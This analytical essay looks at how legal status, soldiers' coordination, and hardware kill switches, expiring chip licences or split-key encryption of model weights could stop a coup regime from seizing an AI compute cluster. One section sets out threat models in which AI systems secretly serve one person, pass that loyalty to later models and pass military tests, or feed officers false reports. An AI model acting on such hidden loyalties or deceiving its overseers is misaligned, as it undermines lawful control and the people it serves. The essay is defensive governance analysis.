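Bostrom also argues that property law may protect foreign investors in the United States better than a treaty would. Congress can override a treaty by a later statute, whereas the Fifth Amendment to the Constitution requires due process and fair compensation when the government takes property, and foreigners can sue under it. He supports the comparison with two broken agreements:

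- In 1943 and 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing that their countries would continue full cooperation on atomic energy after the war unless both decided to end it. The McMahon Act of 1946 cut Britain off from the technology it had helped to develop.
- The Treaty of Fort Laramie (1868) guaranteed the Black Hills of South Dakota to the Sioux. Prospectors found gold there, and the army seized the land in 1876 and 1877. The Supreme Court ruled this an illegal taking in 1980 and awarded $100 million, which the Sioux have refused because they want the land back.

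In both cases a government broke its promise once the thing at stake became valuable, and in the second the penalty came a century late, when d was close to zero for everyone responsible. But lawful governments broke those promises, and the comparison with property law changes if the government is unlawful. A usurper has already broken the constitution that contains the Fifth Amendment, and investors would need domestic courts to enforce the amendment. The regime may have closed those courts or intimidated the judges. A treaty at least has some enforcers whom the regime can't arrest. Bostrom accepts that no legal framework is immune to extraordinary political forces, and suggests combining several kinds of protection, including physical ones.

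In the online discussion of Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, one commenter wrote that Donald Trump had ensured that the American government "cannot credibly guarantee anything at all", so foreign governments would never accept the plan. Bostrom called this an overstatement. He replied that international investors still wanted American assets and that the interest rate on 30-year government bonds, although it had climbed since 2020, was not very high by historical standards. If people had lost faith in other American commitments but still trusted the country's financial commitments and property law, that would support his case for relying on property rights.

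The reply was that people can buy American assets without trusting America. A fund manager who expects a crash may still have to stay invested, because competitors will do better until it happens. A crash in the United States would also bring down other economies, and the United States would probably recover first.

Bond prices are a poor measure of the danger to a cluster. They reflect the chance that a government will repay its debts, and a regime could keep paying bondholders while its soldiers occupied the cluster's building. A nervous bondholder can also sell the same afternoon, which the owners of a cluster can't do.

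Another commenter objected that investors in a Chinese company would have weaker property rights and face more interference from the state and the party. Bostrom answered that his model, by definition, exists only where investors have reasonably reliable assurances, so the objection makes a Chinese version less likely rather than less desirable. That answer fairly defends the model, but it assumes the reliable assurances that the owners of a cluster would be trying to obtain. The owners would need those assurances from whoever might later seize power in the host country, who will not have signed anything.

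## The case that legal status works through the people who must carry out the order

Whoever seizes power can't take a cluster alone. He needs soldiers to open the gate, engineers to run the machines, and officers who hear about the raid to stay in their barracks. Many members of this coalition joined on the night of the coup, without knowing how it would end. The treaty could restrain the regime if it helped enough of them to refuse at the same time.

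In *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, Dragu and Polborn (2013) argue that law can restrain a ruler because he depends on officials to carry out his orders. Officials who fear punishment after he falls will drag their feet when he orders something illegal. They have to do it together, though, because he can easily replace one slow official. This argument responds to Jean Bodin, Thomas Hobbes and John Austin, who thought it incoherent to say that law can limit a government, because the government would have to bind itself. Dragu and Polborn's argument instead treats a government as many people, whose cooperation the ruler needs.

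### How a known rule helps people refuse together

The classic model of this problem comes from Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*. He asks why a ruler would ever respect his citizens' rights if he controls the government. In the simplest version, which Weingast (2005), in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty*, uses again, there is one ruler and there are two citizens, who can also stand for two groups:

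1. The ruler decides whether to violate the rights of both groups, of one, or of neither.
2. Each group decides whether to resist or put up with it, without knowing what the other will do.
3. Resistance is costly, and it succeeds only if both groups resist.

If the ruler attacks both groups, both would gain by resisting together, but each may hold back for fear of resisting alone. He does even better if he attacks one group and shares the proceeds with the other. The favoured group then gains nothing immediately by resisting. It has a reason to help only if it expects to be attacked later and thinks helping now will earn it help then.

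The groups must also agree on what counts as an attack, which is hard because their interests differ. Weingast doubts they will do so spontaneously, but they can settle it in advance by writing down limits that both accept. When the ruler breaks one of those limits, each group has good reason to expect the other to resist. A ruler who foresees this stays within the limits out of self-interest. Weingast calls such limits self-enforcing.

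He applies the model to England's Glorious Revolution. Whigs and Tories had disagreed for years about how far the king's powers went, and they united only after James II turned on the Tories who had supported him. The Declaration of Rights of 1689 then listed acts that neither party would accept from a later king.

The same reasoning applies to soldiers. Suppose the colonel sends two trucks of soldiers, each under its own lieutenant. Both lieutenants dislike the order, they can't confer, and either truckload could take the cluster alone. The table shows invented payoffs for one lieutenant.

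| His choice | The other lieutenant refuses | The other lieutenant obeys |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | −1 | −10 |
| Obey | −3 | −3 |

Both lieutenants would rather refuse together, and lose 1, than obey together and lose 3. But a lieutenant who refuses alone loses 10, because he faces a firing squad and doesn't save the building. If he thinks the other will refuse with probability q, his expected payoff from refusing is −q − 10(1 − q), which is better than the −3 from obeying only when q is above about 78 per cent. Both may therefore obey even if both want to refuse.

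Small changes to the payoffs make a large difference:

- If each lieutenant expects a later government to put him on trial for obeying, so that obeying costs 5, he needs to be only about 56 per cent sure of the other.
- If he can drag his feet instead of refusing openly, and so loses only 4 when the other obeys, he needs to be about 33 per cent sure. This assumes that a delay by both would also stop the raid.
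- If the colonel offers him a promotion that turns obedience into a gain of 2, he obeys even if he is certain that the other will refuse. This is the soldiers' version of the ruler who shares his proceeds with one group.

The treaty can help by raising q. Without it, one lieutenant might think the army may lawfully requisition a data centre in an emergency, and he can't tell what the other thinks. If both learned in training that no soldier may enter this building without the director's consent, each knows the other also recognises the order as illegal.

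Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, explain law in general this way. In their model, ordinary people punish offenders by withdrawing cooperation or damaging their reputations, and they need a shared standard of what deserves punishment. The model assumes neither a central authority that can punish people nor citizens who naturally like following rules. They predict that this works only if the standard is, among other things, stable, open and clear. *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* similarly reports that economists who study self-enforcing constitutions want the limits on a ruler to be public and sufficiently clear.

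Inviolability is a clear rule, but few soldiers will have heard of it, whereas they all learned about the constitution at school. The host could help by teaching the rule to nearby units and making unauthorised entry a crime under its military code. A usurper could repeal that law by decree, but he would alert everyone to his plans by doing so.

### Joining the side that seems to be winning

The lieutenants also have to guess whether the coup will succeed. Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* that such guesses decide most coups, drawing on 300 hours of interviews with participants and a dataset of 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. As The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains, people in the middle of a coup can't easily tell whether it is working, and choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous. They therefore join the side they think most others will join, even if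 they dislike it.

*The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017), a review of Singh's book, describes two other explanations that Singh rejects. One treats a coup as a battle that the more skilful side wins. But both sides want to rule the country without ruining it in a civil war, so the losers usually flee or surrender once they start losing. The other treats a coup as a violent election, in which officers back the side they agree with. Most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana said their politics had little to do with their choice. They were thinking of their own interests and their responsibility for their soldiers.

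Plotters can exploit this by what Singh calls "making a fact". Australian Outlook describes it as bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has already joined. The plotters seize the main broadcasting stations and announce that they have won, spending little time on their grievances if they follow Singh's advice. The announcement may persuade enough officers to join to make it true. Generals do this better than captains because they have more connections and influence.

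This weakens the hope that a treaty will sway the army, because officers who set their own political beliefs aside will probably set aside their opinions about international law too. But the treaty could still influence an officer who doesn't care about it, as long as he expects other officers to balk at breaking it. A visible refusal at the cluster would also contradict the claim that the whole army has joined, and nine foreign governments could spread the news through channels that the plotters don't control. News of a successful raid, however, would help the plotters, because soldiers in control of the most closely watched building in the country look like the winning side.

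Orbach accepts the general theory but thinks Singh goes too far in dismissing ideology. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and his data leave out every coup before 1950. In July 1944 both the German plotters and their opponents assumed that soldiers would not follow the generals while Hitler lived, so the plot collapsed once it was clear he had survived. In February 1936 junior officers occupied much of central Tokyo, and some undecided officers seemed ready to join them until the emperor, whose authority even the rebels regarded as divine, ordered the army to put them down.

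These examples support the idea that a shared belief can coordinate an army, but they also show how strong and widely shared that belief must be. Every Japanese officer knew that every other officer would treat the emperor's order as final, and no host agreement has nearly that much authority among soldiers.

### Judges and engineers

A judge has an advantage over a lieutenant because rulings are public. If a court declares the raid illegal within hours, every officer hears the ruling and knows the others have too. But Mahmud's survey of rulings on coups suggests that judges, too, try to side with the winner. A ruling also helps most on the first night, but the regime may already have closed the court by then.

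The engineers are probably better placed to resist than soldiers or judges. They are few, they know one another, and the regime can't quickly replace them. They can also work slowly and blame the hardware. Legal status can help them by clarifying whose orders count. Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids UN staff to take instructions from any government, and a host agreement could impose the same rule on the cluster's staff. An engineer who received an order from the colonel would then know that his colleagues had promised to refuse such orders.

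The regime can still question the engineers one at a time and tell each that the others have already agreed. Foreign staff may hope their embassies will get them out, but local staff have families in the country. The owners could promise in advance to pay and resettle anyone who refuses. That would make refusing alone less risky, but soldiers could quickly raise the risk again by threatening the engineers with guns.

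### Moscow, Seoul and New York

Two cases show soldiers failing to carry out an attack on a protected place, but both places were parliaments, whose status comes from a country's own constitution. A third case involved a treaty with the UN, but the government was lawful and wasn't trying to seize power.

In August 1991 senior Soviet officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev in Crimea and declared a state of emergency. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, based himself in its parliament building in Moscow and declared their emergency committee unconstitutional. The plotters prepared to storm the building with special forces. Orbach, following Singh, says the plotters had much more power than Yeltsin's side. But Yeltsin's supporters spread misinformation that the plotters were decrepit old men without support and that soldiers were abandoning them in large numbers.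 The plotters became almost certain that their troops would not obey, and called off the attack at the last moment.

After the coup had failed, officers of Alpha, the KGB unit that was to lead the assault, said they had refused to take part. By then, having refused reflected well on them, so it is hard to know how firm they were on the night. They had reason to hesitate. In January 1991 Alpha had helped storm the television tower in Vilnius, where civilians died, and leaders in Moscow then denied having ordered it. Its officers could expect to be blamed again, which is consistent with Dragu and Polborn's argument.

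The constitution gave Yeltsin's supporters a common cause in 1991, but the rumours and the fear of blame probably mattered too. In September 1993 Yeltsin dissolved the parliament by decree, and the Constitutional Court ruled that he had broken the constitution. On 4 October army tanks shelled the same parliament building on his orders. The law was at least as clear as in 1991, but this time enough of the army obeyed for the attack to go ahead.

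The South Korean case is more recent and better documented. On the night of 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, and a military decree banned political activity, including that of the National Assembly. Article 77 of the constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's members demands it, so the members had to meet and vote. Police closed the gates, and special forces broke windows to get in. Staff piled furniture in the corridors and sprayed the soldiers with fire extinguishers. The troops never forced their way into the chamber. At about one in the morning the 190 members there voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it before dawn.

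At Yoon's impeachment trial, Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the special forces, testified that Yoon had told him by telephone to break down the door and drag people out. Yoon denied it. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defence Command testified that he had received a similar order from his commander and had told reinforcements not to cross the bridge to the Assembly. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025, it attributed the quick vote to citizens' resistance and to the passive way soldiers and police carried out their orders.

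The criminal courts have since punished people at several levels. In February 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection, and his defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, to 30 years. The national police chief, whose officers had closed the gates, received 12 years. Yoon appealed. The next Korean officer who receives such an order has good reason to expect a trial if he obeys, so he needs less confidence that his colleagues will also refuse before he refuses himself.

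For the owners of a cluster, the result in Seoul is less encouraging than it first appears. Soldiers did enter the building, and most were slow rather than openly defiant. A few hours' delay was enough for the Assembly because its members only needed to vote. A similar delay would help a cluster's owners only if they used the time to act.

The New York case, *United States v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (1988), is legally the closest of the three to a cluster's position. The Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) had an office in Manhattan for its observer mission to the UN. In 1987 Congress banned PLO offices in the United States "notwithstanding any provision of law to the contrary", and the attorney general sued to close the mission. The UN objected that closing it would breach its 1947 Headquarters Agreement with the United States.

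Judge Edmund Palmieri ruled against the government. American courts accept that Congress can override a treaty, but they read a statute as consistent with a treaty if they can. Palmieri found that Congress had not clearly said it meant to override the Headquarters Agreement. The statute named neither the agreement nor the mission, so he held that it did not apply to the mission. The government did not appeal, and the mission stayed open.

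Here a host agreement changed what a government did, without sanctions or military force. But that result depended on an attorney general who went to court before closing the office and then accepted the ruling against him. The State Department had also opposed the closure. A regime that governs by decree could supply the explicit wording that Palmieri found missing, or ignore the judge. Palmieri's reasoning would help most in the early stages of a self-coup, when a president still wants his actions to look legal and the courts are still open.

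### When AI replaces the people who might refuse

All of this assumes that the regime needs people. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar agree that human reluctance to follow illegal orders has been a crucial check on power. They think that mature democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. But they argue that advanced AI could remove this check in three ways:

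- **Loyalty to one leader.** An institution could replace soldiers or civil servants with AI systems that put one person's orders above the law. Nobody would need to plan a coup for this to happen. A head of state might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots obey him, and a government that feared war might deploy them in a hurry.
- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI company could use obedient AI systems to build later ones that secretly serve him. Each generation could pass the loyalty on to the next, until an army bought systems that passed its tests and later took part in a coup.
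- **Exclusive access.** A few people could be the only ones with AI that surpasses human experts at strategy, hacking or weapons design. They could use it to take over military robots that the state already has, or to build their own weapons in secret.

Each of these requires AI well beyond what existed when the three wrote in April 2025, and the first two also require governments or armies to deploy it. But the faction needn't automate the whole army, because coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep the other units from intervening.

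AI could also influence the human soldiers who remain. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI system for strategic advice. Plotters hack it and use it to tell all these officers at once that the coup has broad support and is already decided. Television broadcasts have become a weaker way to convince people that a coup has succeeded. Orbach points out that Turkish plotters seized a major station in 2016 and still failed, because President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone. A trusted AI adviser that gave every officer the same false report would be much harder to contradict, and each lieutenant would lose confidence that the others would refuse.

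A faction that wants the cluster because it has no such AI must still rely on people to capture the cluster. It needs soldiers to seize the site and then engineers to run it, unless the cluster is so automated that almost nobody works there. These people can refuse, and legal status may help them refuse together. But they have to refuse early, because the regime will need fewer of them each day once its own AI is running on the chips.

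The reply fails if the faction already commands other clusters with similar models. If an American president seized power and controlled the data centres that Forethought's proposal would put in the United States, he would lose little if engineers at one site refused to cooperate. The reply also fails if he has robots or drones that can take a building, since fear of a later trial or the sight of other units holding back won't stop them. Secret loyalty creates a different problem. If the models inside the cluster already serve one person, he can use them without sending anyone onto the premises, so there is no visible breach in which staff or soldiers could refuse to take part.

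Forethought proposes making AI systems refuse illegal orders. Its recommendations include training them to follow the law and designing military command so that no one person controls enough of them for a coup. It admits that developers may struggle to specify what an AI system should do in a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree about what is legal. A ban on entering one named building without its director's consent would be easier to specify than a test of who is the lawful president. A cluster's owners could demand such a ban before putting the cluster in the country. But to verify compliance, they would have to inspect the host's military AI, which few armies would allow.

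## The case that legal status is an alarm, and technical disablement does the restraining

Even if the colonel ignores the treaty, the other nine governments hesitate and the soldiers obey him, the owners can still keep him from using the cluster by ensuring that the machines don't work when he gets inside. On this view, the treaty's only role on the night of the coup is to make the seizure obvious, while equipment that the owners installed years earlier restrains the colonel.

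### The atomic plants of 1946

This idea dates from the start of the atomic age. In January 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson of the US State Department asked five consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, how the world might control atomic energy. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed that a United Nations Atomic Development Authority control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make bomb material. The consultants thought that inspectors alone could never police such plants under national control.

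The plants would stand in several countries, and a host might seize one. The consultants did not believe the Authority could defend the plants against "the overwhelming power of the nation in which they are situated". A UN guard might be desirable, but it would be little more than a token.

They relied on two other things, warning and dispersal. An open seizure would be a "clear signal of warlike intent", so other nations would know at once and could act, alone or together. The Authority's charter would spread plants and stockpiles among countries, so that a nation that seized those on its soil would gain no decisive lead over the others. The consultants called this dispersal the real protection. To limit what a nation could seize, the Authority would also keep its stocks of bomb material small and, where practicable, denature them (make them unsuitable for bombs).

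Nobody tried the plan. Bernard Baruch presented an American version to the UN in June 1946, adding a demand that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union feared that the plan would preserve the American monopoly on the bomb, and declined to endorse it in December. The consultants' text, usually called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, gave some grounds for that fear. In its section on the transition, the report assured American readers that atomic plants would remain in the United States throughout, and that if the plan broke down halfway, the country would still be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons".

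Seizing an AI cluster would give much the same warning as seizing a nuclear plant, but spreading clusters across countries would not provide the same balance. The consultants were thinking of a nation that seizes a plant to attack other nations, which could then use their own plants to arm themselves. If a faction uses a cluster to hunt the president's supporters in its own capital, clusters in Canada do not reduce its advantage. The consultants also expected the warning to leave time to prepare, because a country that seized a reactor would still have to make the bombs. Soldiers who seize a trained model can use it as soon as they find someone to run it. The owners of a cluster therefore need something closer to denaturing, which would make the equipment useless to the soldiers.

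### MacAskill's design

The international project that Forethought described in January 2026 includes two measures of this kind. The philosopher William MacAskill, who wrote the description, calls it work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong, but it is specific enough to examine.

Nine countries would found an organisation to build AGI: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which the chip industry depends on. Members would stop training the most advanced models outside the project. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. Other countries and companies could acquire the rest of the equity, but companies would have no vote.

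Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

MacAskill took the pattern from Intelsat, an organisation that several governments set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with about 60 per cent of the votes, but for fourteen kinds of important decision it needed support from members with another 12.5 per cent. This is reasonable evidence that a dominant state will accept limits on its vote, but weaker evidence that it would let others switch off its equipment, since an American company managed the satellite system for the first 15 years.

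Half of the project's computing capacity would be in the United States, partly because electricity is cheap there and partly because Washington might refuse to join otherwise. The plan has two safeguards against the obvious danger:

- The data centres would have kill switches, and the leaders of all the founding members would have access to them.
- If it proves technically feasible, the project would encrypt the model weights and distribute the parts among the founders, and nobody could decrypt them unless six of the nine agreed.

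MacAskill's reason for both is that the United States might defect. His example is an American government that takes full control of the data centres once the project has created AGI. A faction that had seized that government would face the same obstacles.

The plain-English draft of the founding treaty in an appendix makes the organisation the owner of the models, but it doesn't make the premises inviolable or give the staff immunity. It doesn't mention the kill switches or the split weights. Enforcement needs two thirds of the votes, so whoever casts the American 52 per cent could block any enforcement against the United States. MacAskill doesn't say whether one leader could trigger a kill switch alone.

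### How a shared lock works

The project could encrypt the weights with a single key and divide the key instead of the weights, using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979.

Suppose any two of three owners should be able to unlock the model, and the key is the number 7. A straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 4x, encodes the key. The first owner gets the point (1, 11) on that line, the second gets (2, 15), and the third gets (3, 19).

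If the second and third owners compare their points, they see that the line rises by 4 at each step. They can follow it back two steps from 15 to find the key, 15 − 8 = 7. An owner with only one point can draw lines through it that cross the axis anywhere, so he learns nothing useful about the key. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a clock. For a lock that needs six owners out of nine, the project would replace the line with a more complicated curve that takes at least six points to determine.

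A regime in Washington would then have one share and need five more. Any four of the other founders could keep the model locked by withholding their shares.

This protects the weights only while they are in storage. To run a model, the chips need the decrypted weights in memory, and a cluster that is working during a coup will already have them there. The regime could leave it running. To prevent this, the owners would have to design the machines to require fresh approval every few hours and erase the weights without it. Cutting the electricity would also clear the memory, so soldiers who did so carelessly would lock themselves out.

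Locking the weights does not disable the chips. The regime could use them to run a different model, perhaps one that anyone can download, or to train its own, so the owners also need some control over the hardware. If they kept some data centres and weights abroad, as Bostrom suggests, they could still use those, but this would not disable what the soldiers had captured.

### Which controls exist

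*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 proposed controls and rated how close each is to use. The table applies some of these ratings to a cluster that soldiers have seized.

| Control | What it would do after a seizure | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Very little, because the regime decides who enters | Deployable now |
| Suspending a customer's cloud account | Nothing, because the regime has the machines themselves | Deployable now |
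| Checking a chip's location by timing its replies | Reveal that soldiers have moved the chips | Near-term |
| Off-switches built into chips | Stop each chip when its licence runs out | Needs research and development |
| Remote disablement | Slow or stop the chips when the owners withhold a licence | Needs research and development |
| Joint approval of training runs | Stop the regime from training new models | Speculative, with no prototype |

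The controls that already work mostly depend on access to the site or on a company that controls the machines, and a seizure removes both. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) are hopeful about agreements between governments because physical inspection can often substitute for missing technology. But inspection depends on the host's cooperation, so it no longer helps once the new regime has locked the inspectors out.

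The most detailed off-switch design that Ansari describes would place thousands of tiny circuits across each chip, each controlling a part the chip needs to work. Every circuit would have an allowance that runs down as the chip works, and only a licence with a valid digital signature could top it up. When the allowance reached zero, the circuit would shut off its part and the chip would fail. In a gentler version, a chip without a licence would drop to 1 per cent of its normal performance. Intel has sold a product that unlocks processor features in a similar way, but nobody has demonstrated a version that holds out against a hostile state.

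Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop such controls, and another four years to deploy them widely. The owners of a protected cluster could skip some of the second stage, since they need the controls only in their own chips. Scher and Thiergart were more optimistic about one device, a secure processor that would sit beside an existing AI chip and enforce limits on its use. They thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to chips already in use. Seventeen months after their report, Ansari still listed such devices among those that need research.

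*The Closing Window* (2026) similarly recommends that governments require new AI chips to prove their location before they will operate. This remains a proposal, and it would help mainly if the soldiers who seized a data centre moved the chips, because chips left in place would still pass the location check. The paper also favours keeping chips in a few large data centres that governments can track, which makes secret misuse harder but makes each data centre a more valuable target for seizure.

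Until better hardware arrives, the owners would have to rely on cruder methods, such as having staff erase the keys and shut down the machines as the trucks approached. That would require a few minutes' warning and somebody willing to do it.

### When the soldiers have the chips

Off-switches also have to withstand attacks by the regime. Ansari separates attackers by their resources. A company trying to avoid fees would mostly look for software flaws, but a government has laboratories that can open a chip, edit its circuits with an ion beam and read its secrets with tiny probes. A junta that controls the ministries has those laboratories too.

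But these laboratories work on one chip at a time. Suppose, for illustration, that each laboratory took a day per chip and the regime had ten laboratories. A cluster of 10,000 chips would then take almost three years. Ansari also considers doing this to thousands of chips economically implausible. He worries more about a weakness planted during design or manufacture, because it would affect a whole production run. A flaw in the licensing software could do the same. American companies design many of the leading AI chips, so the US government would be better placed than most to arrange such a weakness in advance, and a usurper would inherit it.

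Ansari concludes that breakable hardware is good enough if an attack leaves traces that inspectors can find later, as with the seals that nuclear inspectors use. That standard is sensible for catching a government that cheats in secret but wrong for a seizure, because the owners already know that soldiers are in the building. They need the chips to resist attack until the struggle for power is over, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state.

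A kill switch that works by sending a signal also fails if the colonel cuts the cable before anyone sends it. A licence that expires avoids this problem, because the chips stop when no renewal arrives. But the owners must choose how long each licence lasts. A three-day licence may leave the regime in control of a working cluster for three days, which could be the whole length of the coup. If the owners shorten the licence to six hours, a long fault on the line would stop the cluster even when there is no coup.

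### False alarms and frightened governments

If any one owner can stop the machines, a single mistake could shut down a very expensive cluster. But if most owners must agree, the machines may keep running because a few owners are afraid of the regime.

Suppose each of nine founders has a 2 per cent chance in any year of wrongly deciding to stop the machines, and each of the eight founders other than the host has a 70 per cent chance of acting in a real seizure. Both figures are invented, and the table assumes that each founder decides independently.

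| Founders needed to stop the cluster | Chance of a false shutdown in a year | Chance of a shutdown in a real seizure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.6% | Over 99.9% |
| 2 | 1.3% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 0.002% | 94% |
| 6 | Close to zero | 55% |

On these numbers, requiring two founders instead of one removes most of the false alarms and barely reduces the chance that the switch works when needed. Requiring six lowers that chance to slightly above half. So it matters a good deal that MacAskill doesn't specify how many founders are required, and that his draft treaty would give the host a veto over enforcement.

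In practice the founders would not decide independently. A forged video of soldiers at the gate could fool several of them at once. If the host were the United States, the other eight might all hold back because they depend on it for their defence, and the figures in the last column would then be too high.

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) proposes hardware that can slow AI by degrees, which could make mistakes less harmful. It considers a complete kill switch too drastic for many threats, partly because it would interrupt other work on the same system. The owners could slow the cluster while they investigated, then restore it or stop it. But a regime might still get useful work from a slowed cluster, since tracing a few hundred opponents through phone records may need only a small part of its capacity.

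An expiring licence is also safer than a kill switch when the host regime uses coercion. Suppose the colonel has captured forty foreign engineers and threatens to shoot them if the machines stop. With a kill switch, he needs the other governments only to do nothing, which most were already inclined to do. With an expiring licence that needs six signatures out of nine, he needs five foreign governments to sign for him every few hours. A prime minister might well hesitate to press a switch that could get hostages killed, but she would find it much harder to explain why she kept renewing a junta's licence. The pressure on her would still be terrible, so the owners should settle their policy before anyone is inside the building.

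### Whether a host would accept it

Ansari regards the main objection to remote disablement as political. Whoever can switch off a country's chips has leverage over that country, and many states would refuse to give anyone that power. Researchers have suggested spreading it among several governments, but nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which people often propose as a model for overseeing AI, inspects nuclear sites with the consent of the states concerned and cannot shut them down remotely.

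A host has good reason to worry about ordinary disputes as well as coups. If four founders can stop the cluster by withholding their signatures, they could also threaten to do so during an argument over fishing rights, by which time the country's hospitals and banks might depend on the cluster.

MacAskill expects the United States to join because it would share the costs, attract foreign talent and secure its supply of chips, while still controlling most decisions. The countries that make essential chipmaking equipment could also threaten to withhold it. He thinks these threats might not need to be very credible, because joining would require so little of the United States. His argument is plausible for the voting rules, but a president who accepted that allies could outvote him on the release of a model might still refuse to let eight foreign leaders turn off data centres in Texas.

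Other hosts might see more benefit in the lock. An elected president who distrusts his generals gains something from a lock he can't open, because they would gain nothing by forcing him to try. The lock also makes a coup slightly less attractive. A government that feels secure will mainly notice the loss of control, and a president who plans to stay in office illegally has the strongest reason to refuse. The owners can't know whether a president plans this, but they can decline to ship the chips until he agrees to the lock.

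### What the law adds to the lock

If the lock works, the officers can't use the cluster whether or not a treaty protects the building. If it fails, the treaty's effect again depends on penalties and on soldiers who refuse. A sceptic could conclude that the owners should spend their money on engineers rather than lawyers.

But the lock has to stay intact for years before anybody tests it. Without legal protection, the host could send in safety inspectors, customs officers or police with a warrant, and some of them could be engineers from its intelligence service. They could photograph the equipment, copy keys or fit a device that recorded the licences. Ansari assumes a hurried attacker when calculating that attacks don't scale, but a host with five years of regular access could work slowly. Inviolability lets the director refuse entry to all these visitors, including genuine inspectors. It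 doesn't protect against weaknesses introduced at the factory, so the owners would still need to inspect the chips before installing them.

The treaty can also define the event that stops the machines. Barnard and colleagues proposed a similar rule in 1946. They wanted to ban all national uranium mining, not just mining for military purposes, because it is far easier to spot a banned activity than to judge the purpose of a lawful one. A secret mine would itself be the "danger signal". In the same way, soldiers inside a building that no soldier may enter are a signal, whatever reasons they give.

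However, entry alone is too narrow a trigger. A president could besiege the site, detain the director's family, or persuade the engineers to work for him without sending anyone through the gate. The host agreement would need to name these events too, and some of them are harder to observe than entry. It could cover some of them with a rule that stops the cluster whenever the director fails to confirm, from a place of safety, that her staff are free.

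Finally, the law can authorise the people who disable the data centre. Without a clause that permits it, a foreign official who does so damages property that belongs partly to the host, and the regime could call it sabotage or even an attack. The founders could defend it as a countermeasure, but under international law countermeasures should be reversible where possible. Letting a licence lapse fits that description fairly well, unlike burning out the chips. If the host has agreed in advance that entry ends the licence, nobody has to improvise a legal defence during the crisis.

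In testimony to Canadian parliamentarians about restrictions on AI development in general, published on openparliament.ca, Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described an off-switch as a combination of "technical, institutional and legal capability". A cluster's owners could have excellent hardware and still fail because nobody was sure who had the right to use it.

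The legal process must not delay the shutdown, though. If nine governments have to certify a breach before the cluster is disabled, the regime can use it while they argue over the wording. The treaty should let the licence expire automatically and require a vote to restore it, with the host's vote suspended until the director is back in the building.

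## How regimes that took or kept power unlawfully have treated protected premises

No regime has yet seized an AI cluster from foreign owners. But regimes that took or kept power unlawfully have often sought people who were inside embassies or UN buildings, protected by little more than a treaty. The records of seven such regimes, from Chile's junta in 1973 to the Houthi authorities in Yemen, give some idea of how the colonel might treat the cluster.

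All seven regimes held power unlawfully or faced serious claims that they did. This criterion excludes some well-known raids, such as the one in April 2024, when Ecuadorian police broke into the Mexican embassy in Quito to arrest a former vice-president. The police were acting for an elected president whose right to office nobody seriously questioned.

### Honduras, 2009

In Honduras, a regime less than three months old surrounded a building with soldiers while it sheltered Manuel Zelaya, the president the regime had overthrown. Zelaya had wanted to ask voters whether to call an assembly to rewrite the constitution. The courts ordered him to stop. When the head of the armed forces refused to look after the ballot boxes, Zelaya dismissed him. On 28 June 2009 soldiers arrested Zelaya at home and flew him to Costa Rica. Congress heard a resignation letter that Zelaya denied signing, voted to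 remove him and made its presiding officer, Roberto Micheletti, head of state.

Micheletti insisted that his replacement of Zelaya was a "constitutional succession" ordered by the courts and approved by Congress, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *In Honduras, police rout Zelaya's backers* (2009) reported. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which investigated that summer, called it a coup. Replying to a criminal complaint over the coup, the army's lawyer argued that the army had sent Zelaya abroad because bringing him before a judge would have endangered many lives. Every other government in the Americas condemned the removal, and almost no government recognised Micheletti.

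On the new regime's first day, soldiers briefly detained the ambassadors of Cuba, Venezuela and Nicaragua. Antigua's prime minister said the soldiers had mistreated the ambassadors, and France called the arrests a grave breach of the Vienna Convention.

On 21 September Zelaya slipped back into the country and entered the Brazilian embassy in Tegucigalpa, the capital. About 70 friends and relatives and some diplomatic staff were with him, according to VOA News' *Acting Honduran President Will Not Confront Brazil Over Asylum* (2009). Soldiers surrounded the embassy, and riot police drove his supporters out of the nearby streets. Some of the police's tear-gas canisters landed inside the embassy walls.

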